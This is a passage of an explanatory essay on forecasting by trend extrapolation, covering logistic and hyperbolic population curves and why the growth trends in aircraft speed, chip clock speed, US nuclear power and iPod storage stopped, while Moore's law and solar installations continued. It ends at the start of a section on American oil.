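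Verhulst mainly wanted to find the maximum population of a country. Delmas calculates from Verhulst's 1838 figures that the ceiling for France was about 38.6 million. In his 1845 memoir, Verhulst put the ceiling at 40 million for France and 6.6 million for Belgium, calculating each from the population at three dates. He then decided that his braking term was mathematically unsatisfactory and replaced it. In his second memoir, published in 1847, his ceiling for Belgium was 9.4 million, over 40% higher, although the country had hardly changed. France had 67.39 million people in 2020, according to Planetcalc's *The Verhulst model*, and Belgium now has more than eleven million.

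Verhulst qualified these limits. He wrote that they would hold if laws and customs did not change notably, and that the true law of population was unknown because nobody knew the form of the braking term. His doubt was sensible, since the four forms he tried in 1838 had given similar results over the years for which he had data.

### A limit for the United States

Researchers largely forgot Verhulst's work for some eighty years, until two American biostatisticians, Pearl and Reed (1920), independently arrived at the same equation in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*. They assumed that a population grows in proportion to its size and to the unused capacity of the land to support it. They argued that as the population fills the country, people have fewer children and immigrants lose their reasons to come. They fitted the curve to the censuses from 1790 to 1910 and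 got a ceiling of 197 million.

*The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) compared the curve with three later censuses. The curve was 1.6% too high in 1920, a quarter of a per cent too low in 1930 and 3.7% too high in 1940. If the population had kept growing at its 1900–1910 rate, it would have reached 163 million by 1940, about 24% above the census count. Pearl and Reed were right to expect growth to slow over those thirty years, and they estimated the slowdown closely.

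The 1940 result made them wonder whether conditions had changed. They had always said their curve would hold only if there was no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" in the conditions of growth, and had promised to calculate a new one if the evidence called for it. They fitted a new curve to all the censuses up to 1940, and the ceiling fell to 184 million. They said they could not tell which curve would do better in 1950 and hoped to comment after that count, but Pearl died five days before the paper came out.

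The table compares their curves with the census counts, in millions. The later counts come from Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*. The last column extends the 1900–1910 growth rate.

| Year | Census | Curve of 1920 | Curve of 1940 | Constant growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 151 | 149 | 144 | 197 |
| 1960 | 179 | 159 | 153 | 239 |
| 1980 | 227 | 175 | 166 | 350 |
| 2000 | 281 | 185 | 174 | 512 |

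The population passed 197 million in the 1960s, after years of high postwar birth rates. The exponential forecast for 2000 is much too high, and the logistic forecasts are much too low. The 1940 curve was less accurate than the 1920 curve at every date in the table, although it used thirty more years of data. It had fitted the past more closely, with a typical error of 0.9 million on the censuses from 1790 to 1940, against 1.4 million for the 1920 curve. The Depression had slowed growth in the 1930s, and this lowered the ceiling of the 1940 curve.

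By the rule of thumb from the 1994 simulations, the original fit should have been fairly safe. On Pearl and Reed's curve, the population in 1910 was 47% of the way to the ceiling, and census errors are far smaller than 10%. An error of 20% in the ceiling would have put the true value below 240 or 250 million, but the population passed that before the end of the century. The rule failed because the simulated data came from logistic curves, so it accounts for measurement errors but not for the possibility that the quantity follows some other curve or that its ceiling moves.

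Texas A&M University fitted a logistic curve to all the censuses up to 2000 and got a ceiling of 442.5 million, more than twice the ceiling calculated in 1920. The curve fits the early period poorly, since it gives a population of 7.8 million for 1790, when the census counted 3.9 million. Seattle Central College's *About United States Population, 1790-1940* concludes that growth since 1940 doesn't fit the logistic model at all.

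Because of the proviso about changed conditions, a failed forecast need not refute Pearl and Reed's theory. But the proviso doesn't make their ceiling more reliable, since nobody in 1920 could know whether the conditions of the next eighty years would resemble those of the last hundred and twenty. Modis similarly limits his forecasts to "natural circumstances", which include any type of event that already occurred during the period of the data. A competitor's new product is therefore no excuse for a failed sales forecast if competitors launched products during that period. This is stricter than a general appeal to changed conditions, but people can still argue afterwards about whether a baby boom is a new type of event.

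The statistician Ronald Fisher objected to Pearl's method at a conference in Geneva in 1927. Delmas quotes him calling the logistic "an admirable curve for interpolation over short ranges", and Fisher also accepted it for short forecasts when nothing better was available. But census offices had something better, because they recorded people's ages. A country with many young women will probably have many births in the next twenty years, whatever the curve through its past totals looks like. Fisher thought it foolish to ignore this, and said that taking ages into account in Britain might lead to very different conclusions from the logistic curve.

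### S-curves in succession

Yule noticed that the percentage growth rate of a logistic quantity falls from the beginning, so a population whose percentage growth rate is steadily rising can't be following a single logistic curve. He suggested that such a population might be passing from one cycle of growth to another, as when a farming country begins to industrialize.

A series of such cycles can add up to exponential growth even though each one levels off. Suppose that each S-curve in a series adds ten times as much as the one before and reaches its midpoint ten years later. In ten years, each curve will be at the stage its predecessor has reached today, but ten times as large, so the total will also be ten times as large. After another ten years, it will be a hundred times as large as today. (This is exact for a series without a first curve and very nearly true once a few curves have gone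 by.) More generally, if each curve is q times as large as the last and comes T years later, the total doubles on average every T × ln 2/ln q years.

The total rises unevenly if each S-curve climbs quickly compared with the time between curves. For example, if three S-curves add 9, 90 and 900 to a starting value of 1, and each takes 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of its rise, the total's growth rate swings between about 4% and 50% a year. The total seems to level off near 10, then 100, then 1,000.

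Suppose a forecaster fits a logistic curve to the data four years after the midpoint of the first rise. The total is just over 10 and growing by less than 4% a year, and the curve fits the past very well. The data cover almost all of the first rise, so by the rule of thumb the ceiling should be quite certain. Ten years later the total is 100. The second S-curve had already begun when the forecaster fitted the curve, but it contributed only 0.2, about 2% of the total, which is easy to mistake for measurement error.

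This is how a forecaster can extend a well-fitted curve and predict a plateau that doesn't happen. But the plateau is real if no new S-curve follows, and if each new one adds only as much as the last, the total rises roughly in a straight line. Kurzweil's reply to the puppy argument therefore holds only if new S-curves keep arriving and keep getting bigger. The curve of the total gives little sign of whether more will arrive, so a forecaster has to look at what people are developing.

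Curves with two rises are easy to fit once both rises have happened. Hau, Amorim and Bergamin Filho (1993) tested ten formulas on epidemics of smut, a fungal disease of sugar cane, in which the disease spread, slowed down and then spread again. All ten fitted well, including some that added two S-curves together, such as two logistic or two Gompertz curves. But two full logistic curves have six constants in total, and data from before the second rise can determine only the three for the first curve.

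## Which trends stopped, and what stopped them?

Pearl and Reed's curve for the population of the United States levelled off far too low. Forty years later, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois made the opposite error with the population of the world. They fitted a curve that has no ceiling and reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

### World population

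Their paper, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, came out in the journal *Science* in November 1960. It starts from a difference between people and fruit flies. Flies in a bottle compete for room, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. People cooperate, so a larger population might be better at feeding and protecting itself, and its percentage growth rate might rise with its size. Growth of this kind is faster than exponential. It follows a hyperbola, like the curve that gave *The Economist* its "blade hyperdrive". The three fitted theirs to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ:

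N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the date in years, and the bracket is the time left until doomsday. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population doubles whenever the time left halves. In 1960 there were 67 years to go, so the next doubling should have taken about 33 years, the one after it 17, and the one after that 8. Infinitely many doublings fit in before November 2026. (The margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way.)

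The formula matched the historical estimates with a typical error of 7%. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought they were extrapolating only slightly, because doomsday lay 4% beyond their last observation. The 4% figure is roughly right if one counts years from the birth of Christ. But their assumption was about the size of the population, and they extrapolated it to infinity when nobody had tested it above three billion people.

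The table sets the formula's values for the middle of each year against the World Bank's *Population, Total for World*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

In 2026 the world has about 8.3 billion people. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula matched the actual population more closely than many demographers' projections did, and that the population began to fall behind the formula around 1993. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) attributes both observations to the historian Alan MacEachern.

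The trend had broken long before 1993, although the table agrees with that date. According to the World Bank's *Population Growth for World*, the population grew by 2.12% in 1963, when the formula gave only 1.6%. By 1975 there were 12% more people than the formula predicted. From about then on, the actual growth rate was lower than the formula's, and the curve gradually caught up with the population. The formula therefore looked most accurate in 1993, thirty years after the growth rate had peaked. Someone who compared only the totals would have become more confident in the formula just as it was about to fail, but comparing the growth rates would have revealed the problem. Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, puts the actual rate below 1% by 2020, when the formula gave more than 15%.

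Population growth slowed because it had come from a one-time fall in death rates, not from cooperation in the way von Foerster's formula assumed. He had treated that fall as part of a loop that would keep speeding up. Dean Spears, an economic demographer at the University of Texas, explains in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that families weren't having many more children than before, but sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease kept more of those children alive. Death rates can fall only so far, and parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer of them. Education, paid work and contraception also gave women more say in how many children they had, and families who moved to cities no longer needed children to help on the farm.

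Anyone could have known in 1960, from biology alone, that the formula had to fail before its date. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the world's people. If every one of them gave birth every nine months and nobody ever died, the population would grow by about a third a year, and the formula requires faster growth than that from late 2023. Like the limit on a puppy's growth, this limit is of little use, because it rules out infinite growth and little else.

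Demographers knew more. In 1958 the United Nations had projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, within a few per cent of the actual figure. Birth rates had already fallen in most of the countries that industrialized early, so there was a precedent for what was coming elsewhere. Spears says there was never any reason to expect such fast growth to last, and some academics wrote to *Science* at the time calling the forecast absurd. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen is more forgiving. "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right," he told Popular Science, adding that nobody then knew the peak was so close. Both may be right, because Spears is talking about whether growth would slow and Cohen about when.

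Von Foerster may not have believed his doomsday prediction. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern questions whether the paper was a warning, a satire or a mathematical parlour trick, and notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician. Von Foerster defended the paper in print in a serious tone and never wrote about population again. His archive shows that he first planned to have humanity "choke" to death on the predicted day, then changed this to being squeezed to death.

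The paper seriously proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children. According to UN estimates reported by the Austrian newspaper Kurier in *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), the average has fallen from four children per woman in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, and the population will peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The world has come close to the family size von Foerster wanted, mostly without such a mechanism. China and India used coercion, but Spears thinks birth rates there would probably have fallen anyway.

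### Aircraft speed

Official speed records for aircraft go back to 1906. A few of them show the trend:

| Year | Aircraft | Record (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | 41 |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C | 429 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71A | 3,530 |

Between 1906 and 1965, the air speed record doubled about every nine years. It then rose by only 6% over the next eleven years, and the SR-71, an American spy plane, has held it since July 1976. At the old pace, the record would now be around 300,000 km/h, about seven times the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity.

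Heat is one reason. Air that piles up against the nose of an aircraft gets hotter as it is squeezed, and the rise in temperature grows with the square of the speed. At the height where fast jets fly, the air is at about 217 kelvin (−56 °C), and where it comes to rest against the aircraft its temperature is

T = 217 × (1 + 0.2 × M²) kelvin

where M is the Mach number, the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At Mach 2 this gives 117 °C. Ordinary aluminium alloys begin to weaken not far above that, which is why the designers of Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, stopped at about Mach 2. At the SR-71's record speed, about Mach 3.3, the formula gives over 400 °C, and Lockheed had to build the plane mostly of titanium.

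But people have flown much faster. In 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane that a bomber carried into the air, reached 7,274 km/h. It didn't count for the record because it could not take off by itself. The heat burned through part of its lower fin, but the pilot landed safely. So engineers knew how to fly at twice the speed of the SR-71, though only for a few minutes and at great expense, and armed forces had less and less reason to pay for it. Ballistic missiles carried bombs faster than any aircraft could, satellites took over much of the spying, and a bomber that flew high and fast was no longer safe from anti-aircraft missiles.

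Airliners stopped getting faster for different reasons. In the 1960s American officials expected a market for some 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Concorde entered service in January 1976, six months before the SR-71's record, and only fourteen ever carried paying passengers, all for the national airlines of the two countries that built them. Concorde burned about three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, and oil prices had risen sharply during its development. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom, which closed many of the routes where speed would have been most valuable. A crash in 2000 killed 113 people, and the last Concorde retired in 2003. Most passengers cared more about cheap tickets than about saving three or four hours over the Atlantic, though a few were happy to pay for the speed.

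Futurists also like to tell a story in which extending the speed trend worked. In 1953, the story goes, the US Air Force plotted vehicle speeds over time, extended the curve, and found to its own disbelief that machines would reach orbital speed within about four years and the Moon soon after. Sputnik reached orbit in 1957. The story is unconfirmed and seems to rest on later retellings.

As a rough check, the aircraft speed record doubled a little less than five times from 1906 to the end of 1953, or once every nine and a half years. At that rate, reaching orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, would have taken four and a half more doublings, which puts the first satellite in the late 1990s. Getting 1957 requires adding rockets to the chart or drawing a curve that bends upwards like von Foerster's. Either choice is defensible, but the predicted date then depends as much on the choice as on the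 data. The United States had no space programme of any kind until 1954, so if the chart existed, no one hurried because of it.

### Processor clock speed

A processor works in time with a clock, and each tick lets its transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) take another step. In 1993 Intel's first Pentium ran at up to 66 megahertz, or 66 million ticks a second. Late in 2004 a Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz (GHz), or 3.8 billion ticks a second. Over that period, clock speeds doubled every two years. If that pace had continued, a desktop computer would now run at nearly 8,000 GHz. The fastest desktop chips reach about 6 GHz, in short bursts.

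The industry did not plan for this. Its joint technology roadmap of 2001 projected clock speeds of about 11.5 GHz in 2010 and almost 29 GHz in 2016.

To see what went wrong, consider what happens when a transistor switches. It charges up a small part of the circuit and discharges it again, and the energy ends up as heat. The power is

P = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the part holds per volt), V the voltage and f the number of switchings per second. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens to this product when engineers make everything smaller. Suppose they shrink every length by a factor of 1.4 and lower the voltage by the same factor. The capacitance falls by 1.4, V² falls by 2, and the smaller transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Each transistor then uses half as much power, and twice as many fit on the same area. The chip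 runs faster and has more transistors, and each square centimetre gives off no more heat than before.

This rule, Dennard scaling, is why the clock trend lasted as long as it did. It depends on lowering the voltage each time transistors shrink. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the amount depends on the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on. If the supply voltage falls, the threshold has to fall with it, or the transistor becomes slow. But every tenth of a volt off the threshold multiplies the leakage by ten or more. That ratio comes from the thermal energy of the electrons, so making the transistor smaller doesn't help. Chip voltages fell from 5 volts in the 1980s to little more than 1 volt by the early 2000s, then stayed near that level.

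If the voltage stays constant while transistors shrink by a factor of 1.4 and the clock speeds up as before, each transistor uses as much power as it used to. Twice as many fit on the same area, so the heat per square centimetre doubles with every generation. Even if designers keep the clock speed the same, the heat density rises by 40%. The last Pentium 4s already gave off about 100 watts from roughly one square centimetre, more than ten times the power density of a kitchen hotplate. In October 2004 Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz version. It then turned to putting two processors on one chip, and transistor counts kept rising.

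This trend had the most exact warning of any here. Dennard's own paper noted that the leakage below the threshold would not scale with the rest. At a conference in February 2001, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, said that if the trend in heat continued, chips would reach the power density of a nuclear reactor by about 2005 and of the surface of the Sun by about 2015. He meant that this could not happen and that designers would have to change course. This was the puppy argument, except that Gelsinger could say what the limit was and roughly when the industry would hit it. The roadmap that projected 29 GHz came out the same year.

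The limit of 4 to 6 GHz applies to silicon chips in ordinary computers cooled by fans. Enthusiasts have pushed processors past 9 GHz by cooling them with liquid helium.

### US nuclear power

The United States had about 7 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear generating capacity in 1970 and 37 GW in 1975, a doubling time of about two years. At that pace it would have had over 1,000 GW by the mid-1980s. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, expected more than a thousand reactors by 2000. The country had 104 that year, with a capacity of about 98 GW, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about ten, even though it allowed for growth to slow a great deal.

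Part of the mistake was in forecasting electricity demand. From the end of the Second World War until 1973, American electricity consumption grew by about 7% a year, which doubles it every decade. If this had continued, the country would have needed six times as much power in 2000 as in 1973. But growth fell to less than half the old rate after the oil crisis, and in 2000 Americans used only about twice as much as in 1973. A plan based on 7% growth would have been three times too high even if reactors had kept their expected share of the market.

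Nuclear reactors finished in the 1980s cost several times as much per kilowatt, after inflation, as those from around 1970, and took more than ten years to build instead of about five. The newer plants were bigger and more complicated, and regulators kept adding safety requirements, sometimes when plants were half built. Interest rates also rose, which hurt utilities that had to borrow for a decade before selling any power. People have long disagreed about how much of the extra cost to blame on regulation. When a rule forces a builder to tear out finished pipework, the expense appears in the accounts as labour and interest, so the effect of regulation is hard to separate from other causes even in hindsight.

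Orders for nuclear reactors peaked in 1973 and dried up by 1978, and utilities never completed any of the reactors they ordered between 1975 and 1978. The boom was therefore over before the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, although many people date its end to the accident. The accident did add to the troubles of plants already under construction.

Nuclear capacity kept growing until about 1990, even after orders had declined, because reactors ordered earlier were still coming on line. Capacity reflected decisions made ten years before, so the change was visible much sooner in new orders. Physics did not cause the decline. France, whose state utility built dozens of similar reactors to a few standard designs, got about three-quarters of its electricity from them by 2000.

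### iPod storage

The last case is small, and it has the best-looking data. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) used to run a large laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and he needed to convince sponsors that computing was changing fast. He showed them how much storage about $400 would buy in an iPod, Apple's pocket music player:

| Year | Storage (gigabytes) |
|---|---|
| 2003 | 10 |
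| 2004 | 20 |
| 2005 | 40 |
| 2006 | 80 |
| 2007 | 160 |

He then extended the series a few years and asked what people would do with all that memory in their pockets. If the trend had continued, an iPod would have held 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The largest iPod on sale that year held 128 gigabytes, less than the largest had held ten years earlier. The best iPhone, which cost more, held 256.

Brooks remarks that Gregor Mendel would have been proud of his data, presumably aware that Mendel's pea counts are famous for fitting the theory a little too well. Apple's actual iPod range was less regular than Brooks's data, since the $399 model of late 2005 had 60 gigabytes, but storage did grow at close to a doubling each year.

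He argues that the trend collapsed once an iPod could hold any reasonable person's whole music collection. Apple advertised the 160-gigabyte model as having room for 40,000 songs, more than three months of continuous play. A customer with 2,000 songs had no use for another doubling of capacity. This seems right, but it leaves out two things that happened at the same time. Apple moved its players from small hard disks to flash memory, which cost more per gigabyte, and buyers accepted less storage because flash was lighter and tougher. Listeners also began to stream music from the internet.

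Pocket storage has since started growing again. In 2025 Apple offered an iPhone with 2,000 gigabytes, eight times the 2017 maximum, because people now fill their phones with video. So the demand that ran out was for storing songs. The forecast for 2017 was still wrong by a factor of several hundred. Knowing in 2007 that video was coming would have led a forecaster to expect more storage, but it could hardly have made the forecast accurate.

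### What stops a trend, and who can see it coming

Brooks says an exponential trend can fail because it hits a physical limit, because it saturates its market, or because the process was never exponential. World population is an example of the last, since a single long fall in the death rate produced growth that looked exponential for a while. His list needs additions to cover the other cases.

| Cause | Where it acted | What people could know beforehand |
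|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Clock speed; aircraft, in part | The limit, and roughly when designers would reach it |
| Rising cost | Reactors, Concorde | That each step was getting dearer, though not where buyers would give up |
| Satisfied demand | iPods; fast military aircraft, in part | Roughly how much anyone could use, for the purposes then known |
| Regulation | Supersonic flight over land; reactors, in part | What the public objected to, though not what governments would do about it |
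| Changed human behaviour | Births; growth in electricity use | The direction, from countries further along, but not the date |

Physical limits are the easiest to foresee, because engineers can calculate them without waiting for the trend to slow. But trends usually stop before reaching them. In most of these cases, people could have taken the next step but decided it wasn't worth the money or trouble. Pilots had already flown faster than the SR-71, for example, and France went on building reactors. Clock speed is the exception, though even there the limit was how much heat buyers would tolerate in a desktop computer.

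Rising costs are another kind of warning, and they often appear while the trend still looks healthy. The costs of American reactors began to rise when capacity was still doubling every couple of years. Rising costs alone don't show that a trend is about to stop, because buyers may be willing to pay them for a long time. It also matters who is paying for each further step and what they get for it. By the time Concorde entered service, it was fairly clear that the payers were two governments and a small number of rich passengers.

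Regulation can be partly predictable, as the US ban on supersonic flight shows. For about six months in 1964, American officials had jets fly supersonic over Oklahoma City several times a day to see how people would react, and thousands complained. A forecaster who knew about these tests would have had good reason to doubt that Concorde would ever fly from New York to Los Angeles, but could not have known that the ban would come in 1973. Unlike a physical limit, a ban can also be repealed. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the US aviation regulator to repeal this one.

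Changes in human behaviour are the hardest of these causes to put a date on. Demographers in 1960 had seen birth rates fall in Europe and North America, but they still could not say when rates would fall in Asia or Latin America. The planners of American power stations had less to go on, because after a quarter of a century of 7% growth they had no example of what customers would do if energy suddenly became expensive.

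The data showed almost no sign of the coming stops. Clock speeds and iPod storage were doubling on schedule until a year or two before they stopped, and in 1960 world population was growing faster than ever. A logistic curve fitted to Brooks's five points has no ceiling, because the percentage growth in his table never falls. The people who saw a stop coming, Gelsinger above all, were looking at something other than the trend. He looked at heat, and others looked at order books or the number of children in a family.

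## Which trends continued past their predicted end?

Chip makers went on fitting more transistors on a chip after engineers predicted that transistors would stop shrinking. Those predictions rested on physics as sound as Pat Gelsinger's in 2001, when he correctly predicted that heat would soon force chip designers to change course. Solar power and American oil production also rose far above the levels at which experts expected them to flatten or fall.

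### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, made the forecast now called Moore's law in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), when he was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor. He asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the package over more of them, but with too many, a flaw in the silicon is likely to ruin the chip. Moore put the best number in 1965 at about 50. It had been doubling every year, and he saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

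In 1965, Gordon Moore predicted that a chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had drawn a line through five points, from 1959 to 1964. He extended it by about ten doublings, more than the puppy's owner needs to get from 20 kg to an elephant. Unlike the owner, he checked for limits up to the number he predicted. Engineers could already place components two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 would fit on about a quarter of a square inch. He also considered manufacturing flaws and heat, and found no fundamental obstacle in either.

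Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that yearly doubling had roughly held since 1959, and he attributed the growth to three causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger, finer lines fit 32 times as many components into the same area, and better design contributed a further factor of about 100 by wasting less of the surface. He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer. But a new type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, already packed its parts almost as tightly as possible, so better design could add perhaps another factor of four. Without the gains from design, growth since 1959 would have been 640-fold, or one doubling every 21 months. Moore forecast a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

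The management researcher Ethan Mollick (2006) points out that the new memory chips then failed because natural background radiation disrupted them. The last fourfold increase never happened, and growth slowed almost at once instead of over five years. Moore's new rate was still right. Yearly doubling from 65,000 components would have given 67 million by 1985, but the largest memory chips around then had about two million.

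### Limits that chip makers got round

Peter Lee of Microsoft Research once joked that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. Some of them had good reasons:

| Date | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | Photolithography, which prints circuits with light, will be too coarse by the mid-1980s | Chip makers still use it |
| 1999 | The insulating layer inside a transistor will be too thin to get any thinner by about 2012 | Thinning stalled by 2003, and Intel changed the material in 2007 |
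| 2005 | Moore: transistors will reach a fundamental limit in 10 to 20 years | They still shrink, but slowly |
| 2022 | Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia: Moore's law is dead | Nvidia's largest processor had 80 billion transistors that year and 336 billion in 2026 |

Mollick recounts how some firms developed expensive replacements for photolithography, but photolithography kept improving and stayed ahead of them. Chip makers moved from visible light to ultraviolet, whose shorter waves print finer lines. When they could not get below a wavelength of 193 nanometres, they put water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image, then exposed the same layer several times. Since 2019 the most advanced factories have used light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

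Physicists at Bell Labs gave the 1999 warning. A transistor has an electrode, the gate, which switches the current beneath it on and off through a thin layer of insulator. A thinner layer gives the gate better control, but the physicists found that silicon dioxide stops insulating properly when it is only about four atoms thick. They were right, and leakage became a serious problem well before 2012. Intel avoided the problem by using a hafnium-based insulator, which gives the gate the same control through a thicker layer. Later designs wrapped the gate around three sides of the channel that carries the current, and then around all four.

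The physicists had found a limit for silicon dioxide, and people took it for a limit on transistors.

### Has Moore's law ended?

The answer depends on which quantity the law is about.

| Quantity | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Components per chip, doubling every year | Ended in the mid-1970s |
| Transistors in the largest processors, doubling every two years | Continues, from 2,300 in 1971 to 336 billion |
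| Transistors per square millimetre | Still rising, but far more slowly than before |
| Cost per transistor | Roughly flat since about 2012 |
| Clock speed | Almost flat since 2004 |

The growth from 2,300 transistors to 336 billion amounts to 27 doublings in 55 years, almost exactly the rate Moore gave in 1975. But about seven of those doublings came from using more silicon, and the processor of 2026 is two large chips side by side. Density has grown more slowly. TSMC of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, began mass production of its 2-nanometre generation in late 2025, three years after the previous generation. The density of a typical chip rose by about 15%, whereas doubling every two years would have nearly tripled it.

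TSMC does not publish its prices, but press reports have put the price of its newest wafers (the silicon discs it cuts into chips) 10% to 50% above that of the previous ones. With 15% more transistors on each wafer, a single transistor would be between 4% cheaper and 30% more expensive. In 1965 Moore expected the cost per component to fall by 90% in five years. Huang was right by that standard to call Moore's law dead, and his complaint was about cost. Gelsinger, by then head of Intel, replied within days that the law was alive and well, but he was counting the transistors in a package, which may hold many chips.

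Mollick shows that the definition of Moore's law began shifting early. Moore wrote first about the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component, and then about the most complex chips. Industry writers later applied the law to memory chips alone, and then to processor speed. Memory chips doubled in density about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, and people adopted that pace as Moore's law after the fact. The law is hard to refute if people can redefine it whenever the industry changes, so anyone betting on it needs to agree first on what to count.

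### A forecast that people worked to fulfil

People brought about the future that Moore's law predicted, whereas Chesterton's prophets describe a future that people then refuse to bring about. The Computer History Museum's *2015* explains that Moore wanted to encourage customers to design their computers around the most advanced chips, and that his prediction became self-fulfilling.

Competition helped keep the trend going. At the end of the 1970s, most American firms were late with the 64K memory chip, which stored about 64,000 bits, because they tried to use techniques meant for the next generation. Mollick argues that this would once have delayed the chip for everybody and slowed the trend. But Japanese firms, which had caught up through a joint research programme with their government, improved their older designs and reached the market almost two years before most of the Americans. Costs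 fall quickly as a factory makes more chips, so latecomers had to match prices that their rivals had already cut. Firms lost money if they fell behind the expected pace or spent too long trying to get ahead of it.

From the 1990s, the chip industry set out the expected pace in joint roadmaps. A chip maker can't produce finer transistors until other companies supply suitable lenses, light sources, chemicals and measuring instruments, and none of those companies wants to be ready years before the rest. The roadmap gave them all the same dates and marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so researchers could see which problems to work on.

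This can't be the whole explanation, because the same roadmaps set clock speed targets that chips never reached, although firms had every reason to meet those too. A shared forecast can bring money and effort to a problem and make sure the parts are ready at the same time, but it can't help if the problem has no solution.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published the best-known series of forecasts that wrongly predicted a plateau. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* reproduces a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares the IEA's outlooks with the solar capacity installed each year. Every outlook starts at about the current level of yearly installations and stays there. When the next year's figure was higher, the IEA raised the starting point and again predicted no growth in yearly installations.

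Commercial forecasters did not do much better. *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, an article in the trade journal PV Tech, gives two of their forecasts from 2019.

| Forecast | What it gave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2010 | 180 gigawatts (GW) installed in total by 2024 | The world passed this in early 2015 |
| BloombergNEF, 2019 | 124 to 157 GW added in 2021 | About 170 GW |
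| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | Yearly additions no higher than 120 to 125 GW through 2024 | About 600 GW in 2024 alone |

According to pv magazine, a study of all the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 found that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but its projections of solar growth were far too low. The agency defends its outlooks as scenarios, which show what existing or announced policies would lead to. If policies stay fixed, growth stops when they run out. But as panels became cheaper, governments adopted more ambitious policies and more people bought panels without a subsidy, and a scenario with fixed policies leaves out much of this.

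Solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Since the mid-1970s, each doubling of the total number produced has cut the price by a fifth or a little more. With a cut of exactly a fifth, the price P depends on the total output to date Q as

P = P₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−0.32)

where P₀ and Q₀ are the values at the start. The exponent is −0.32 because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8. Lower prices bring in new buyers, their orders add to the total, and the price falls again. For this loop to produce exponential growth on its own, yearly sales have to double whenever the total doubles, so a price cut of 20% must be enough to double demand. If buyers respond less strongly, growth slows. Between 2010 and 2025, total capacity doubled about six times and yearly additions about five times, so the response was a little weaker than that.

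Germany and then China subsidized solar power while it was still expensive, which paid for much of the early experience. Since 2010, prices have fallen faster than the formula implies, from about $2 a watt to around 10 cents. Some of that fall came from factories making too many panels and selling them at a loss, which can't keep driving prices down for long. REN21's *Renewables 2025 Global Status Report* (2025) lists oversupply as a cause of the record-low prices of 2024, when yearly additions rose by nearly a third to 602 GW.

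The latest figures show slower growth. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the IEA expects nearly 600 GW of additions in 2025 and slightly less in each of the next few years, because of slowdowns in China and the United States. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* puts the 2025 additions just above 600 GW, which brought the world's total to about 2,800 GW. It also reports growth of around 12%, which must refer to yearly additions, since 600 GW is more than a quarter of the capacity that existed a year earlier.

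The IEA's scenario for current policies again shows annual solar additions staying flat, at an average of 540 GW a year until 2035. A second scenario, in TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, averages 650 GW. This time the agency has a more specific reason, which according to pv magazine is the difficulty of fitting so much solar power into the grid. Panels in the same region all produce most around midday, so each new one adds power when there is already plenty. Batteries can move some of it to the evening, and the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* reports about 110 GW of new battery storage in 2025. The agency's record is a reason to doubt its forecast, but annual additions will stop growing at some point, so a forecast of a plateau will eventually be right.

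### American oil

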